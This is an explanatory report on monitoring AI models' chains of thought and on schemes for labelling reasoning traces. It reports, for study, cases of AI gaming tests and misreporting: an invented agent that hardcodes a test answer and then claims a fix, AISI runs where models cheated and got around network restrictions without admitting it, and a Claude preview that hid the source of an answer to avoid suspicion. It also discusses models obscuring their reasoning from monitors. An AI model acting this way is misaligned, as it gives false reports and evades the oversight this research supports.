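# Monitoring the Chain of Thought of AI Models for Safety

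## What a reasoning trace is and what it means to monitor one

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT), is the text an AI model writes before it answers or acts. Product documentation also calls it "thinking" or "reasoning tokens". Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading this text for signs of deception, bad intent or error. An automated system called a monitor, often itself a language model, usually does this reading. It checks the trace, the model's actions or both, and flags suspect cases.

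Interest in monitoring has grown because companies now deploy models as agents, which browse the web, run code and work through long tasks with little supervision. *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), a technical primer that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December, says that an agent's mistakes and departures from its instructions do more harm when it has access to more systems and more depends on its work. The primer's examples of high-stakes settings include critical national infrastructure and financial services. A monitor there would have to detect honest mistakes as well as unauthorised actions and strategies, early enough to trigger an automatic safeguard or call in a person. The primer also acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

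### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model computes a probability $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$ for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far, $x_1, \dots, x_t$. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This loop produces both the trace and the answer, and the software uses a marker to identify where the trace ends.

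The loop matters for safety because a single run limits how many calculations can build on one another. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer works on the numbers (activations) that the layer below it produced for the current token and all earlier ones, so information moves only up the stack and forward along the text. In a stack of $L$ layers, a chain of calculations that each depend on the previous result can pass through at most $L$ layers in a single run. The model can return a result from the top of the stack to the bottom only by writing it out as a token, which enters at the bottom on the next run. After $k$ written tokens, the longest possible chain is about $kL$ layers, or 100,000 for a model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens.

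To multiply 47 by 36, a model can write down the partial products, 1,410 and 282, then read them back and add them. If it writes nothing, it must compute both products and their sum within its fixed number of layers. A large model may well manage that, but a calculation with many thousands of dependent steps will not fit. The text also leaves out most of what happens in a run, because one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers.

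At first, people got traces by asking for them in the prompt. Researchers found in 2021 and 2022 that models gave better answers when told to think out loud. Those early traces were ordinary output, and developers had trained all of the models' output to look helpful and harmless. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and DeepSeek and others soon after, learn to write traces through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, writing a trace and then an answer each time, and a grader scores the answers. Training then makes every token in the successful attempts more likely, including those in the trace. Traces get longer when working through a problem at length succeeds more often than guessing.

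In the pure form of this method, the grader does not read the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the trace to the model's activations, because training shapes both only through their usefulness in reaching a rewarded answer. The trace may therefore contain things that the model has been trained never to put in an answer, such as an intention to cheat, and much of the hope for monitoring depends on this.

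Long traces are now normal. In mid-2026, OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* recommended starting with GPT-5.5 for most reasoning work and described it as using reasoning tokens before it responds. According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, customers cannot turn off thinking in Claude Mythos Preview.

### Who can read it

The company that runs a model can keep every token. Its customers mostly cannot see them, and at Anthropic their access has narrowed over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, as AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary along with an encrypted copy of the original that the customer cannot read. By July 2026 Anthropic was telling developers that what they see "is never the raw chain of thought". On many of its models the default is now an empty field, and the customer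 has to request even the summary. (The hidden thinking costs the same either way.)

OpenAI's hosted models follow a similar rule. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written about o3 and o4-mini, explains that users get reasoning tokens only in summarised form, "for safety". Raw traces are available from gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights OpenAI has released for anyone to download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how to pass the raw trace along, and adds that the company's hosted models will not offer this for the time being. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can read its raw trace, whichever developer made it, because they have access to each token the model generates.

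There is a safety argument for keeping traces private. Korbak and colleagues point out that users who could see traces might spot and report problems, but that publication would also push developers, for legal and reputational reasons, to train traces to look safe, which would make them unreliable as evidence. They make no recommendation either way. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the large developers, declines to recommend disclosure. The worry is reasonable, but it is also convenient for companies that may prefer to keep their traces to themselves, and it leaves outsiders depending on the developer's account of what the traces contain. This is a particular problem for regulators. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) includes trace monitorability among twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use and classes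 it as verification, but a regulator with only a summary could verify little.

### Visibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Three properties of a trace are easy to confuse. Visibility is whether a given reader can see the text, and in what form. Faithfulness is how closely the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given behaviour from the evidence it is shown.

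An invented case pulls them apart. A coding agent has to repair a program that handles dates, and a set of automated tests will check its work. It writes this trace:

> Test 14 fails on 29 February. Rewriting the calendar table would take too long. I will return the expected date for that one input. Then every test passes.

It then makes the edit and reports: "Leap-year bug fixed."

Suppose the four sentences are an accurate record of how the model settled on its edit, and the customer's monitor sees only the closing report. The trace is faithful, but the customer has no visibility and no chance of catching the cheat. (A monitor at the developer that reads the trace would catch it at once.)

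Suppose instead that the full trace is published, but saving time had nothing to do with the decision. The model took the shortcut because the prompt resembled a test exercise, and it didn't write that reason down. Everyone can read the trace, but it is unfaithful. It also doesn't help a safety team find out whether the model behaves differently when it appears to be under test. It does reveal the shortcut, though, so a trace can be monitorable for one behaviour and useless for another.

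In the final case, the trace is hidden again and its stated reason is still false, but the monitor sees the edited code. A line that returns a fixed answer for a single date is hard to miss, so the cheating is monitorable from the model's actions even though the trace is neither visible nor faithful.

Most published definitions of monitorability are this broad. AISI's primer defines it as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, from "its actions, outputs, and other available evidence". OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from earlier work, which concerns identifying "particular aspects of a model's actions", such as whether it will cause harm. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines monitorability in *Early work on monitorability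 evaluations* (2026) as whatever makes a system easier or harder to monitor, and includes written reasoning as one thing that may help. Any monitorability score depends on the monitor as well as the model. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a weak monitor caught more when researchers let it compute for longer.

Researchers have often used faithfulness as a proxy for monitorability because they had tests for faithfulness first. Korbak and colleagues are wary of this, partly because those tests typically use simple questions that a model may not need its trace to answer.

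### The argument that hard tasks force reasoning into the open

Korbak and colleagues published a position paper in July 2025, with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, AISI and several smaller research groups. It gives two reasons, necessity and propensity, to expect that traces will show misbehaviour.

Some tasks make it necessary for a model to write out its reasoning because, as described above, a transformer has to pass any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps through written tokens. The most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of a company unnoticed, seem to require planning, and planning requires working memory to hold intermediate results. Models also learn from a vast amount of human writing, which gives them a strong habit of using words as people do. Together, these points give what "Chain of Thought Monitorability"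 calls the externalized reasoning property, which is that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its trace as working memory, and by default people can understand that trace.

Some parts of this argument are more secure than others. The architecture forces long serial computations to go through the tokens, but the tokens mean what they appear to mean only because of a habit the model picked up in training, and further training could change it. The authors acknowledge that a model might come to use words in a private sense that nobody can decode. The property also doesn't guarantee that the *relevant* reasoning will appear, since a model could write out the harmless part of a plan and do the incriminating part in its activations.

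Propensity means that models often write down what they are doing even when they could do the task without it. Researchers have found lines such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in traces, and in one case a model explained that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to. In a talk later that year, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) added that models often fail to keep information out of their traces even when instructed to. He also thinks critics overstate how unfaithful traces are because they study tasks too easy to require one. Still, according to the position paper, nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. The difference matters because models could much more easily lose the habit of writing down their reasoning than the need to do so.

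Newer evidence shows how inconsistent the habit is. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each, and that all five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online or getting around network restrictions. Testers had traces to read, but some models wrote almost nothing about the cheating step, since the model itself determines how much it writes before each action. When testers asked afterwards, the models named the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. This doesn't refute the necessity argument, because looking up an answer takes little planning and so requires the model to write little down. In other runs, the model considered in its trace whether an action counted as cheating, then went ahead anyway. That behaviour is worrying, but the trace gives a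 monitor useful evidence of it.

Korbak and colleagues also question whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning, since a single short action may do great damage as people hand AI systems more high-stakes work. Models that can do more in their activations will need the trace for fewer tasks, and Pachocki and colleagues already report that better base models are better at reasoning without one. A future model that knows it is being monitored might obscure its reasoning on purpose. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn that when a task does not require written reasoning, a trace with no signs of misbehavior is not strong evidence of safety. They also caution against protecting traces too rigidly. Training that directly rewards good reasoning steps could make traces less faithful to the model's actual reasoning, but it might also make models safer, and a firm promise never to shape traces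 through training would rule it out.

The paper calls the opportunity fragile, and AISI's later testing supports that. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used AISI's pre-deployment tests of frontier models to track the properties that monitoring depends on. It found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

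### From text to verdict

Getting from a trace to a judgement about a model can take up to four stages. First, a parser, which may be a simple program or another model, splits the trace into steps, which can be clauses, sentences, paragraphs or longer passages. A classifier then labels each step from a fixed list of categories, called the label scheme. In the invented trace, "I will return the expected date for that one input" would count as goal-directed reasoning because it states a plan. Next, a monitor judges whether the trace, alone or together with the model's actions, shows something wrong. Many monitors skip the splitting and labelling and read the whole text at once. The last stage tests the monitor's judgement against the model's behaviour. Someone checks whether the edited code returns a fixed date, and may also delete or rewrite the sentence that announces the plan, let the model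 continue from there, and see whether it still cheats.

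## Splitting a trace into steps and labelling them

Traces from hard problems are long. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected twenty traces from a 14-billion-parameter open model working on difficult mathematics questions, which averaged 144 sentences. Measuring how much of a trace is planning, or how often the model backtracks, requires splitting the trace into steps and labelling what each one does. This involves five decisions: how much text counts as one step, which categories to use and how to define them, what does the classifying, how much surrounding text the classifier sees, and what form its output must take. Each decision can change the final counts.

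### One label per sentence

Bogdan and colleagues split a trace into sentences. They argue that a token is too small to mean much alone, while a paragraph is likely to combine several reasoning steps. A short program can also find sentence boundaries, with the same result every time. Their labelling scheme has eight categories, which they adapted from earlier work and designed for mathematics.

| Label | What the sentence does |
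|---|---|
| Problem setup | Reads or rephrases the problem |
| Plan generation | States or chooses a plan, or comments on how the reasoning should go |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact, a formula or a detail of the problem without calculating |
| Active computation | Does algebra, arithmetic or other work toward the answer |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses confusion, re-evaluates or backtracks |
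| Result consolidation | Gathers or summarises intermediate results |
| Self checking | Verifies earlier steps or calculations |
| Final answer emission | States the final answer |

Active computation made up 32.7% of the sentences and fact retrieval another 20.1%. Plan generation had 15.5% and uncertainty management 14.0%. (The researchers wanted the labels for an experiment on which kinds of sentence change the final answer.)

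The classifier was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and its prompt contained the definitions, the problem and the complete trace. When GPT-4o labelled sentence 12, it therefore had the rest of the solution in its prompt. Access to the later steps probably makes a plan easier to recognise, but a monitor running while an agent works would not have them yet.

GPT-4o had to return a dictionary with one entry per sentence. Each entry listed the sentence's labels and the earlier sentences whose results it used. The label "unknown" was for sentences that fit no other label or were purely stylistic. This fixed format lets a program check that no sentence is missing and count the labels.

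The prompt allows one or more labels per sentence, but the paper assigns each sentence to a single category, so any sentence given two labels presumably had one dropped. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to record a dependency only where a sentence clearly used an earlier result, but to be as comprehensive as possible and make sure that a path led to the final answer. A model that follows the last instruction will report a connected argument even if the trace didn't contain one.

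Prompting a large model to label every trace takes time and money. One can instead train a small classifier on labels the large model has already produced, as Bogdan and colleagues did with a classifier that reads the reasoning model's activations. A classifier trained this way learns the large model's mistakes as well as the labelling scheme.

### Cutting where the kind of thinking changes

A single reasoning step often spans several sentences, so splitting a trace at every full stop breaks up the step. To avoid this, Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026), in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, prompt Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to split and label the trace in a single pass.

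The labels come from a ranking of kinds of thinking that educators have long used. *Remember* means restating information without changing it, *understand* means interpreting it, and *apply* means carrying out a procedure. *Analyse* means breaking a problem into parts and relating them to one another, and *evaluate* means judging something against a standard, as in checking a sum. The prompt reserves *create* for a new path to a solution.

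Llama starts a new segment whenever the solver completes a cognitive operation, so a segment may be a single clause or half a dozen sentences. Connecting phrases such as "So..." go with the operation they introduce. If a higher kind of thinking contains a lower one, as when checking an answer involves redoing the arithmetic, the segment gets the higher label. Llama then writes one line per segment with the text, the label and a brief justification. It must copy the text word for word, so that the segments joined together reproduce the whole trace. This is useful because a language model may drop or tidy text while splitting it, and a program can catch that by comparing the joined segments with the original trace.

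It's less clear when an operation is complete. In one of the prompt's worked examples, a multiplication, an addition and a subtraction form a single *apply* segment. But in a trace about a ping-pong player's score that Llama labelled, two successive calculations form two *apply* segments. Both readings seem to fit the rules. The choice matters because Zoumpoulidi and colleagues report what share of a model's steps falls under each label, and splitting a segment in two raises its label's share. Two people checked the labels and agreed closely with Llama, but they did not score the boundaries. One author looked through 50 samples to check those.

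### The same trace under both schemes

Suppose the coding agent from the previous section, with its failing leap-year test, now writes ten sentences. The table shows the result of applying the two sets of published definitions by hand, though another annotator could defend different choices in a few places. Letters mark the Bloom segments.

| | Sentence | Eight-label scheme | Bloom scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
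| 1 | Test 14 asks for the number of days from 27 February to 3 March 2028. | Problem setup | A: remember |
| 2 | A year that divides by four is a leap year, apart from most century years. | Fact retrieval | A: remember |
| 3 | 2028 divides by four, so February has 29 days. | Active computation | B: apply |
| 4 | That leaves two days in February, and three in March make five. | Active computation | B: apply |
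| 5 | The function returned four. | Fact retrieval | C: evaluate |
| 6 | Wait, maybe I have miscounted. | Uncertainty management | C: evaluate |
| 7 | Counting 28, 29, 1, 2 and 3 gives five again, so the function is wrong. | Self checking | C: evaluate |
| 8 | Rewriting the calendar table would take too long, so I will return five for this one input. | Plan generation | D: evaluate, up to the comma; E: apply, after it |
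| 9 | No other test uses a leap year, so the rest will still pass. | Self checking | F: evaluate |
| 10 | My report will be: leap-year bug fixed. | Final answer emission | F: evaluate |

The first scheme produces ten steps and the second produces six. Four of the five Bloom boundaries fall at the end of a sentence, and the fifth falls at the comma in sentence 8.

In sentences 5 to 7, the agent recalls a result, doubts it and checks it. The Bloom scheme merges these into a single evaluation step, because the highest label replaces the others. Counting how often the agent doubts itself requires a separate label for sentence 6, which only the sentence scheme provides.

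In sentence 8, by contrast, the agent rejects the proper repair as too slow and then settles on a shortcut. The Bloom scheme splits the rejection from the shortcut because it groups "so" with the clause it introduces. But it has no category for plans, so the shortcut is labelled *apply*, like the arithmetic. The eight-label scheme has a label for the plan but doesn't capture the agent's reason for it.

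The totals also differ, with doubt and checking accounting for three of the ten sentences and evaluation for three of the six segments. Saying that the model spends half of its reasoning on evaluation would be correct as a count of segments but would mislead readers about how much of the text is evaluation.

Sentence 8 is also where the agent decides to cheat. Neither scheme marks it, because plan generation covers honest plans equally well.

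### Recording what each step changes

Both schemes record the kind of step but not its content. For example, the label "self checking" on sentence 7 does not record that the sentence checks the result of sentence 4. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also keep the content in *ARBOR*, reasoning that a step's text often cannot show whether the step is a mistake. Deriving that Bob lives in house 5 is useful the first time, redundant the second, and an error if the model has already established that he does not.

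ARBOR's parser gives every step one of seven operations:

- DERIVE adds a result.
- ASSUME opens a branch by adopting a hypothesis.
- VERIFY records a verdict on a result.
- PRUNE closes a branch.
- CONFIRM commits to an answer.
- RESTATE repeats a result without deriving it.
- META covers remarks with no content, such as "Let me think."

Along with the operation, the parser records what the operation acts on, which the paper calls the payload. To make payloads comparable, the researchers write a puzzle schema for each type of task. The schema lists the things in the puzzle, the statements that can be true of them, the permitted moves with their preconditions and effects, the starting position, and the goal. The parser must express every payload in those terms, so "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same entry.

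The parser is a 27-billion-parameter open model from the Qwen family. It labels fifteen steps at a time. Its context includes the previous fifteen steps, with the labels it gave them, and a few labelled examples of similar steps from other traces. The examples helped most, raising accuracy on one task by 3.3 percentage points. Adding the labels of the next fifteen steps slightly reduced accuracy. The parser runs five times on each trace, and each step gets its most common label.

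A separate program, which involves no language model, keeps track of the state of the reasoning. It builds a tree in which each node holds an intermediate result together with everything established on the way to it. One of the paper's examples comes from the 24 Game, where the player must reach 24 from four numbers, here 2, 2, 3 and 3:

1. At step 5 the model lists "3*8, 4*6, 12+12" as possible routes. The program adds three branches for this one step.
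2. At step 9 the model wonders about making 8 and multiplying by 3. That goal is already in the tree, so the program adds nothing new.
3. At step 50 the model tries (3 × 2) × (3 + 2), gets 30 and rejects it. The program creates a node and closes it.
4. At step 53 the model tries (2 × 3) × (2 + 3). The text is different but the calculation is the same, and the program records a repetition.

If the model had returned to that calculation in pursuit of a different goal, the program would have counted it as legitimate reuse.

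At each node the program can also check whether a new result follows from the earlier ones, whether a correct solution is still reachable, and whether a proposed answer is right. These tests can distinguish between steps that are worded similarly. For example, researchers have tried to detect models giving up on ideas too early by searching for words such as "alternatively". According to Li and colleagues, half of the switches found that way left a branch that could not lead to a solution, so the model was right to leave.

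Four language-technology researchers then judged a sample of the flagged steps. They confirmed 78% of those that ARBOR had flagged as unsupported deductions, against 9% for a model trained to score individual steps. For cases where the model continued searching or checking after it had a correct answer, they confirmed 77% of ARBOR's flags, against 11% for a simpler measure. ARBOR had a much smaller advantage on the other two kinds of failure. The researchers confirmed 64% of its flags for repetition, against 62% for a simple measure of text similarity, and only 32% of its flags for abandoned branches, against 27% for switch words. The tree seems to help most when a step contradicts something the model established earlier or continues after the model already has a solution.

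Li and colleagues report parser accuracy of 0.89 or above on each of their three puzzle types, but their scoring is lenient. It accepts certain wrong labels when the difference would not affect the tree or when the parser could not have seen the text that settles it. For instance, the parser may label a fact as newly derived when the reference labels it as restated, provided the payload names the same fact. When labels must match exactly, accuracy ranges from about 0.81 on planning puzzles to 0.93 on the 24 Game. The payload matches the reference exactly in roughly 78% to 85% of the steps that have one. Leniency about labels is reasonable given what the tree needs, but the payload figure is more worrying because the program builds each new state on the earlier ones, so a wrong entry can distort later states.

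The reference labels also have weaknesses. They cover 120 traces and 46,984 steps, too many to label by hand, so a stronger model labelled them, other models relabelled them from the written rules, and a person settled the disagreements. The team also used those traces to develop the parser, so the score of 0.89 doesn't measure how well it works on new ones. A review on new traces was still under way when the paper appeared.

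All of the traces came from Qwen3 models, and according to the paper, the parser would need to be retuned and revalidated for another model family. The method also requires a task with a finite set of possibilities and answers a program can check. That rules out open-ended reasoning, mathematical proofs and agents working with tools, even though safety teams most want to use monitoring on those agents. Nobody could write a complete schema for the leap-year agent's codebase, as one can for a row of houses.

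### Categories written in advance or drawn from the traces

A fixed scheme has no suitable label for behaviour that its designers did not expect. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues found that Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, spent 28.4% of its steps on *remember*, more than twice the share for most of the other models. When they read some of its traces, they found it near the end repeating its intended answer and format, as in "I'll produce answer with final line: The answer is 540." The nearest available label for these steps was *remember*, so the high share does not necessarily mean that the model relies heavily on recalling facts.

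Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, came across a similar habit in a sibling, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and their method gave it a category of its own. The method, LOT, derives its label scheme from the traces:

1. A language model, again Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, reads two traces in which different reasoning models tackle the same question. It describes in words how they differ, and those descriptions become the first categories. The reasoning models appear under code names such as "Omelet", so that Llama cannot lean on what it knows about them.
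2. Llama labels more traces with these categories, and a simple statistical classifier (logistic regression) learns from the labels which model wrote each trace.
3. When the classifier guesses wrong, Llama compares the traces it got wrong and proposes further categories.
4. The process stops after twenty rounds in a row without a new category, or at a limit on the number of training examples.

The team applied this to 24,444 traces from twelve open models. The induced categories beat a fixed scheme from other researchers by 11.7% on average at telling a large Qwen3 model from its smaller versions, though the two did about equally well for several pairs of models on one set of mathematics problems. Few people would have thought to write down some of the categories. For example, two text-only models "visualise" molecules by writing out their structural formulas. A model trained to reason about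 code solved 20% of the problems in a mathematics set by writing a Python function for each, even when the question had nothing to do with programming.

The method has a serious gap for monitoring because it searches only for differences between two models and can stop once it has enough to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a complete list. A habit that both models share produces no category, so if both planned to cheat equally often and in the same way, nothing in the procedure would lead Llama to mention it. Five runs with different random seeds produced similar categories, so the results don't seem to depend much on chance. However, every run used Llama, and the effect of using a different labelling model remains largely untested.

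Li and colleagues took a middle course with their seven operations. They could not settle all the rules in advance, so each time a person resolved a disagreement, they added the ruling to a written rulebook and applied it to all the reference traces. This looks like the better approach for a safety team, because the team knows which behaviours it fears. It can start with categories for those and correct the definitions when awkward cases arise.

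### What a sequence of labels leaves out

Even accurate labels leave out some of the information in a trace, and several of these studies measured how much. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of describing a trace. One records only whether each behaviour occurs, while the other labels every sentence and counts how often each behaviour occurs. Counting improved a classifier's accuracy at telling the smallest Qwen3 model from the largest by 3% to 14%. On the hardest questions, models from different families often used much the same behaviours but at different frequencies.

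Counts still ignore order, so an agent that weighs its options and then acts can have the same totals as one that acts first and looks for reasons afterwards. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues recovered part of the order by recording how often each of their six labels directly followed each label, including itself, which gives $6 \times 6 = 36$ numbers per trace. They added the share of text under each label and the length of the trace, and trained a classifier to predict whether the final answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.676, compared with 0.613 for length alone. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The labels therefore improved the predictions only slightly, and the share that were correct rose from 62.3% to 63.1%. A table of neighbouring labels also cannot connect related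 steps that are far apart.

ARBOR tests more directly what is lost when labels omit these connections. Li and colleagues compared steps where a model made a particular mistake with similar steps where it could have made that mistake but did not. One classifier received the full tree as it was before the step. The other received only the operation labels of the preceding steps and the position in the trace. On the 24 Game, the tree raised AUROC from 0.81 to 0.91 for abandoning a branch that could still succeed, and from 0.64 to 0.77 for returning to a subgoal without having made progress on it. Both classifiers scored 0.87 for continuing to search after finding a correct answer. Recent labels were enough for that mistake because the sign of it was a long run of steps without a check. The tree was less informative on the other two puzzle types.

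The dependency lists in Bogdan and colleagues' prompt are an easier way to keep these connections. In the leap-year trace, the list for sentence 7 would include sentence 4. The lists can cover any subject and need no schema, but they depend on GPT-4o's estimate of which steps rely on which, whereas a program can check a step in ARBOR's tree against the rules of the puzzle.

Sentences that do two things at once are a problem for all of these schemes. ARBOR allows one operation per step, though a step's payload may hold several results, and human reviewers found two steps in which the parser had treated two actions as one. The Bloom scheme prefers the highest label, so a sentence that contains both a judgement and a plan may be labelled only as a judgement. "The test looks wrong, but I will make it pass anyway" contains a doubt and a decision, and if only one label is kept, a count of suspicious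 plans may miss the sentence. Splitting at clauses would keep both parts, but "I will make it pass anyway" is much harder to judge without the first clause.

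## What goal-directed, metacognitive and causal labels capture

Researchers designed most label schemes to study how models solve mathematics problems. Safety teams have other questions, such as what a model is trying to achieve, whether it doubts its own work or suspects it is being tested, and whether it understands what its actions will do. Goal-directed, metacognitive and causal labels identify kinds of sentences that seem relevant to these questions, but a labeled sentence may not be true of the model that wrote it.

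### Goals and plans

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) defines four behaviours, two of which are goal-directed. Subgoal setting means breaking a problem into smaller parts, as in "First I need the number of days in February." Backward chaining means starting from the desired result and working out what would produce it. For example, a model that has to make 60 from 4, 7 and 8 is chaining backward if it writes "60 is 4 times 15, so I need a 15", but not if it writes the same calculation forward, as "7 plus 8 is 15, and 4 times 15 is 60".

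Gandhi and colleagues studied why reinforcement learning helps some models more than others by training two small open models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on a number game of this kind. Qwen, which already showed some of the four behaviours before training, improved far more. Llama caught up when the researchers first gave it examples that contained the behaviours, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. A model can therefore learn the form of planning from text whose content is mistaken, so a label that detects the form doesn't show that the content is correct.

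*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer scheme, with seventeen labels in five groups. *Problem structuring* covers dividing a problem into parts or subgoals, and *strategic planning* covers proposing an overall approach. One of the paper's examples of a strategic plan, from a geometry problem, is "we can subtract the areas outside it from the area of triangle ABC." The two labels belong to different groups because the scheme treats subgoals as analysis of the problem and a plan as a new suggestion.

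Labeling backward chaining should help an auditor see which result a model treats as fixed. Suppose an agent has to report whether a drug trial worked, and writes "The report needs a positive result, so I should leave out the two worst sites." It has started from the conclusion and is choosing the evidence to fit. But "60 is 4 times 15, so I need a 15" gets the same label in a number puzzle, where this reasoning is proper because the puzzle sets the result. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor has to know whether the task set the result or left it open.

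It is also difficult to tell from a sentence whose goal it describes and how long that goal will last. Suppose the coding agent with the leap-year bug writes "I need every test to pass." The user may have asked for that. It may also be an aim for the current step, which the agent will drop once it moves on to the documentation. Or the model may have a lasting tendency to seek a high score from any automated grader, whatever the user wants. Reinforcement learning could produce such a tendency, since it rewards attempts that satisfy the grader.

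The prompt usually shows whether the user set the goal. It takes more runs to tell whether an aim is lasting or only serves the current step. A temporary aim should disappear when the step is finished or another method makes it unnecessary, while a lasting aim should turn up in unrelated tasks, including ones where it works against the user. For example, the user could tell the agent that test 14 is wrong and that the program should follow the real calendar even if the test fails. If the agent still changes the code to pass test 14, that is some evidence that it has an aim of its own, though it may have overlooked the instruction.

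Anthropic had to make this kind of judgement about early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, which misbehaved in several internal tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case in which the model had to delete some files, but the user had forgotten to provide a tool for it. The model emptied the files instead. In another test, it came across the answer to a numerical task in a database it was not supposed to read. It then gave a confidence interval that was "tight but not implausibly tight" to avoid suspicion.

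Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the users' tasks by unwanted means, and that it had no unrelated hidden goal. This is easy to accept for the emptied files. The confidence interval is harder, because no user had asked the model to hide where its answer came from. The concealment may have served only that one task, or it may reflect a more general tendency to avoid being caught. A sentence announcing the plan to hide the source would fit either explanation. (Some safety schemes add labels for harmful intent, but those classify what a plan would do and leave open whose goal it serves.)

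A model's actions sometimes reveal an aim that no sentence in its trace states. AISI once mistakenly set up a test that no model could solve. One model kept trying and, as Help Net Security reports, ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems. AISI does not think the models in these tests were trying to deceive anyone, but their traces often didn't mention the cheating, so a low count of suspicious plans is weak evidence that a model didn't cheat.

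### Doubts, checks and changes of direction

The other two behaviours in Gandhi and colleagues' scheme are metacognitive. Verification means checking a result, and backtracking means giving up an approach after finding a fault in it. Chen, Wu and colleagues divide metacognitive behaviour more finely. *Self-monitoring evaluation* covers reviewing the reasoning for errors, *strategy regulation* covers adjusting the overall approach, and *branch changing* covers switching to a different line of reasoning. Typical metacognitive sentences begin with "Wait", "Let me check" or "Alternatively".

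If sentences about checking and doubt mean what they appear to mean, they help an auditor decide how much to trust an answer. An answer that passed a real check deserves more confidence than one that did not. A model that expresses serious doubt in its trace but none in its answer is also worth flagging.

Chen, Wu and colleagues tested whether such sentences accomplish anything. Most of their traces came from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model released in January 2025, working on school competition mathematics. They treated each paragraph as a step that could have more than one label, though 82.2% of steps received only one. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, labelled most of the 277,534 steps, using a prompt the team had tuned against its members' own labels. The team then compared traces that ended in right answers with those that ended in wrong ones, and examined what models do after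 they first reach an answer.

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, an open model from the Qwen team, often check their answers after producing them, but these checks achieved very little. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, and all five corrections concerned formatting. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added almost nothing that could reveal a mistake.

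In one of the successful exceptions, a geometry problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that a quadrilateral could not have an area of 288 if the triangle around it had an area of only 81. It attributed the contradiction to the coordinates it had been using, which were there only to draw the figure, and started again without them. The scheme calls the middle step *causal attribution*, because it gives the reason for the contradiction and so identifies what to change. This step is rare in these traces, many of which start again without identifying what went wrong.

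The team tested whether fuller reflection would help in 62 cases where one of the two models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace just after the first wrong answer, then gave the model instructions and examples for finding the cause of an error, considering alternatives and adjusting its strategy. The models reached the right answer in 43 cases, so they could evidently correct more errors than they had on their own. But asking a model to find the cause of an error also suggests that there is one, and some second attempts would probably have succeeded anyway. Chen, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which kind of reflection made the difference.

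The results also depend on the model. The team repeated the analysis on MiniMax-M2, a newer open model whose traces averaged 431 steps, compared with 139 for DeepSeek-R1. In MiniMax-M2, traces with a larger share of self-monitoring were more often correct, which was not true of the earlier models. This is only a correlation, since a model may write more checks when a problem is going well. Still, "Let me check" may be informative in one model and nearly meaningless in another, so an auditor would have to test each model separately. All three are open models from 2025, and the frontier models that companies now deploy may behave differently.

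Reconsidering an answer can also make it worse. In *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied factual questions, where a model often reaches the right answer early in its trace and then discards it. They put the same questions to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with thinking on and off, and kept only those where the setting consistently determined whether the answer was right. After further filtering, 6,973 questions remained. The model was right only with thinking on in 4,830 of them, and only with thinking off in the other 2,143. Because of the selection, these figures don't give the rate for ordinary questions, but they suggest that a step labelled as backtracking may be where the model gave up the correct answer.

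Some of a model's remarks about its own reasoning are probably false. While counting Sudoku grids, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about "references I found", and eventually settled on a wrong answer, citing "the time I've spent and the references I recall". It presumably had no references, only what it had retained from training. It has learned to write like people, who use such phrases when they have looked something up.

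### Remarks about being tested

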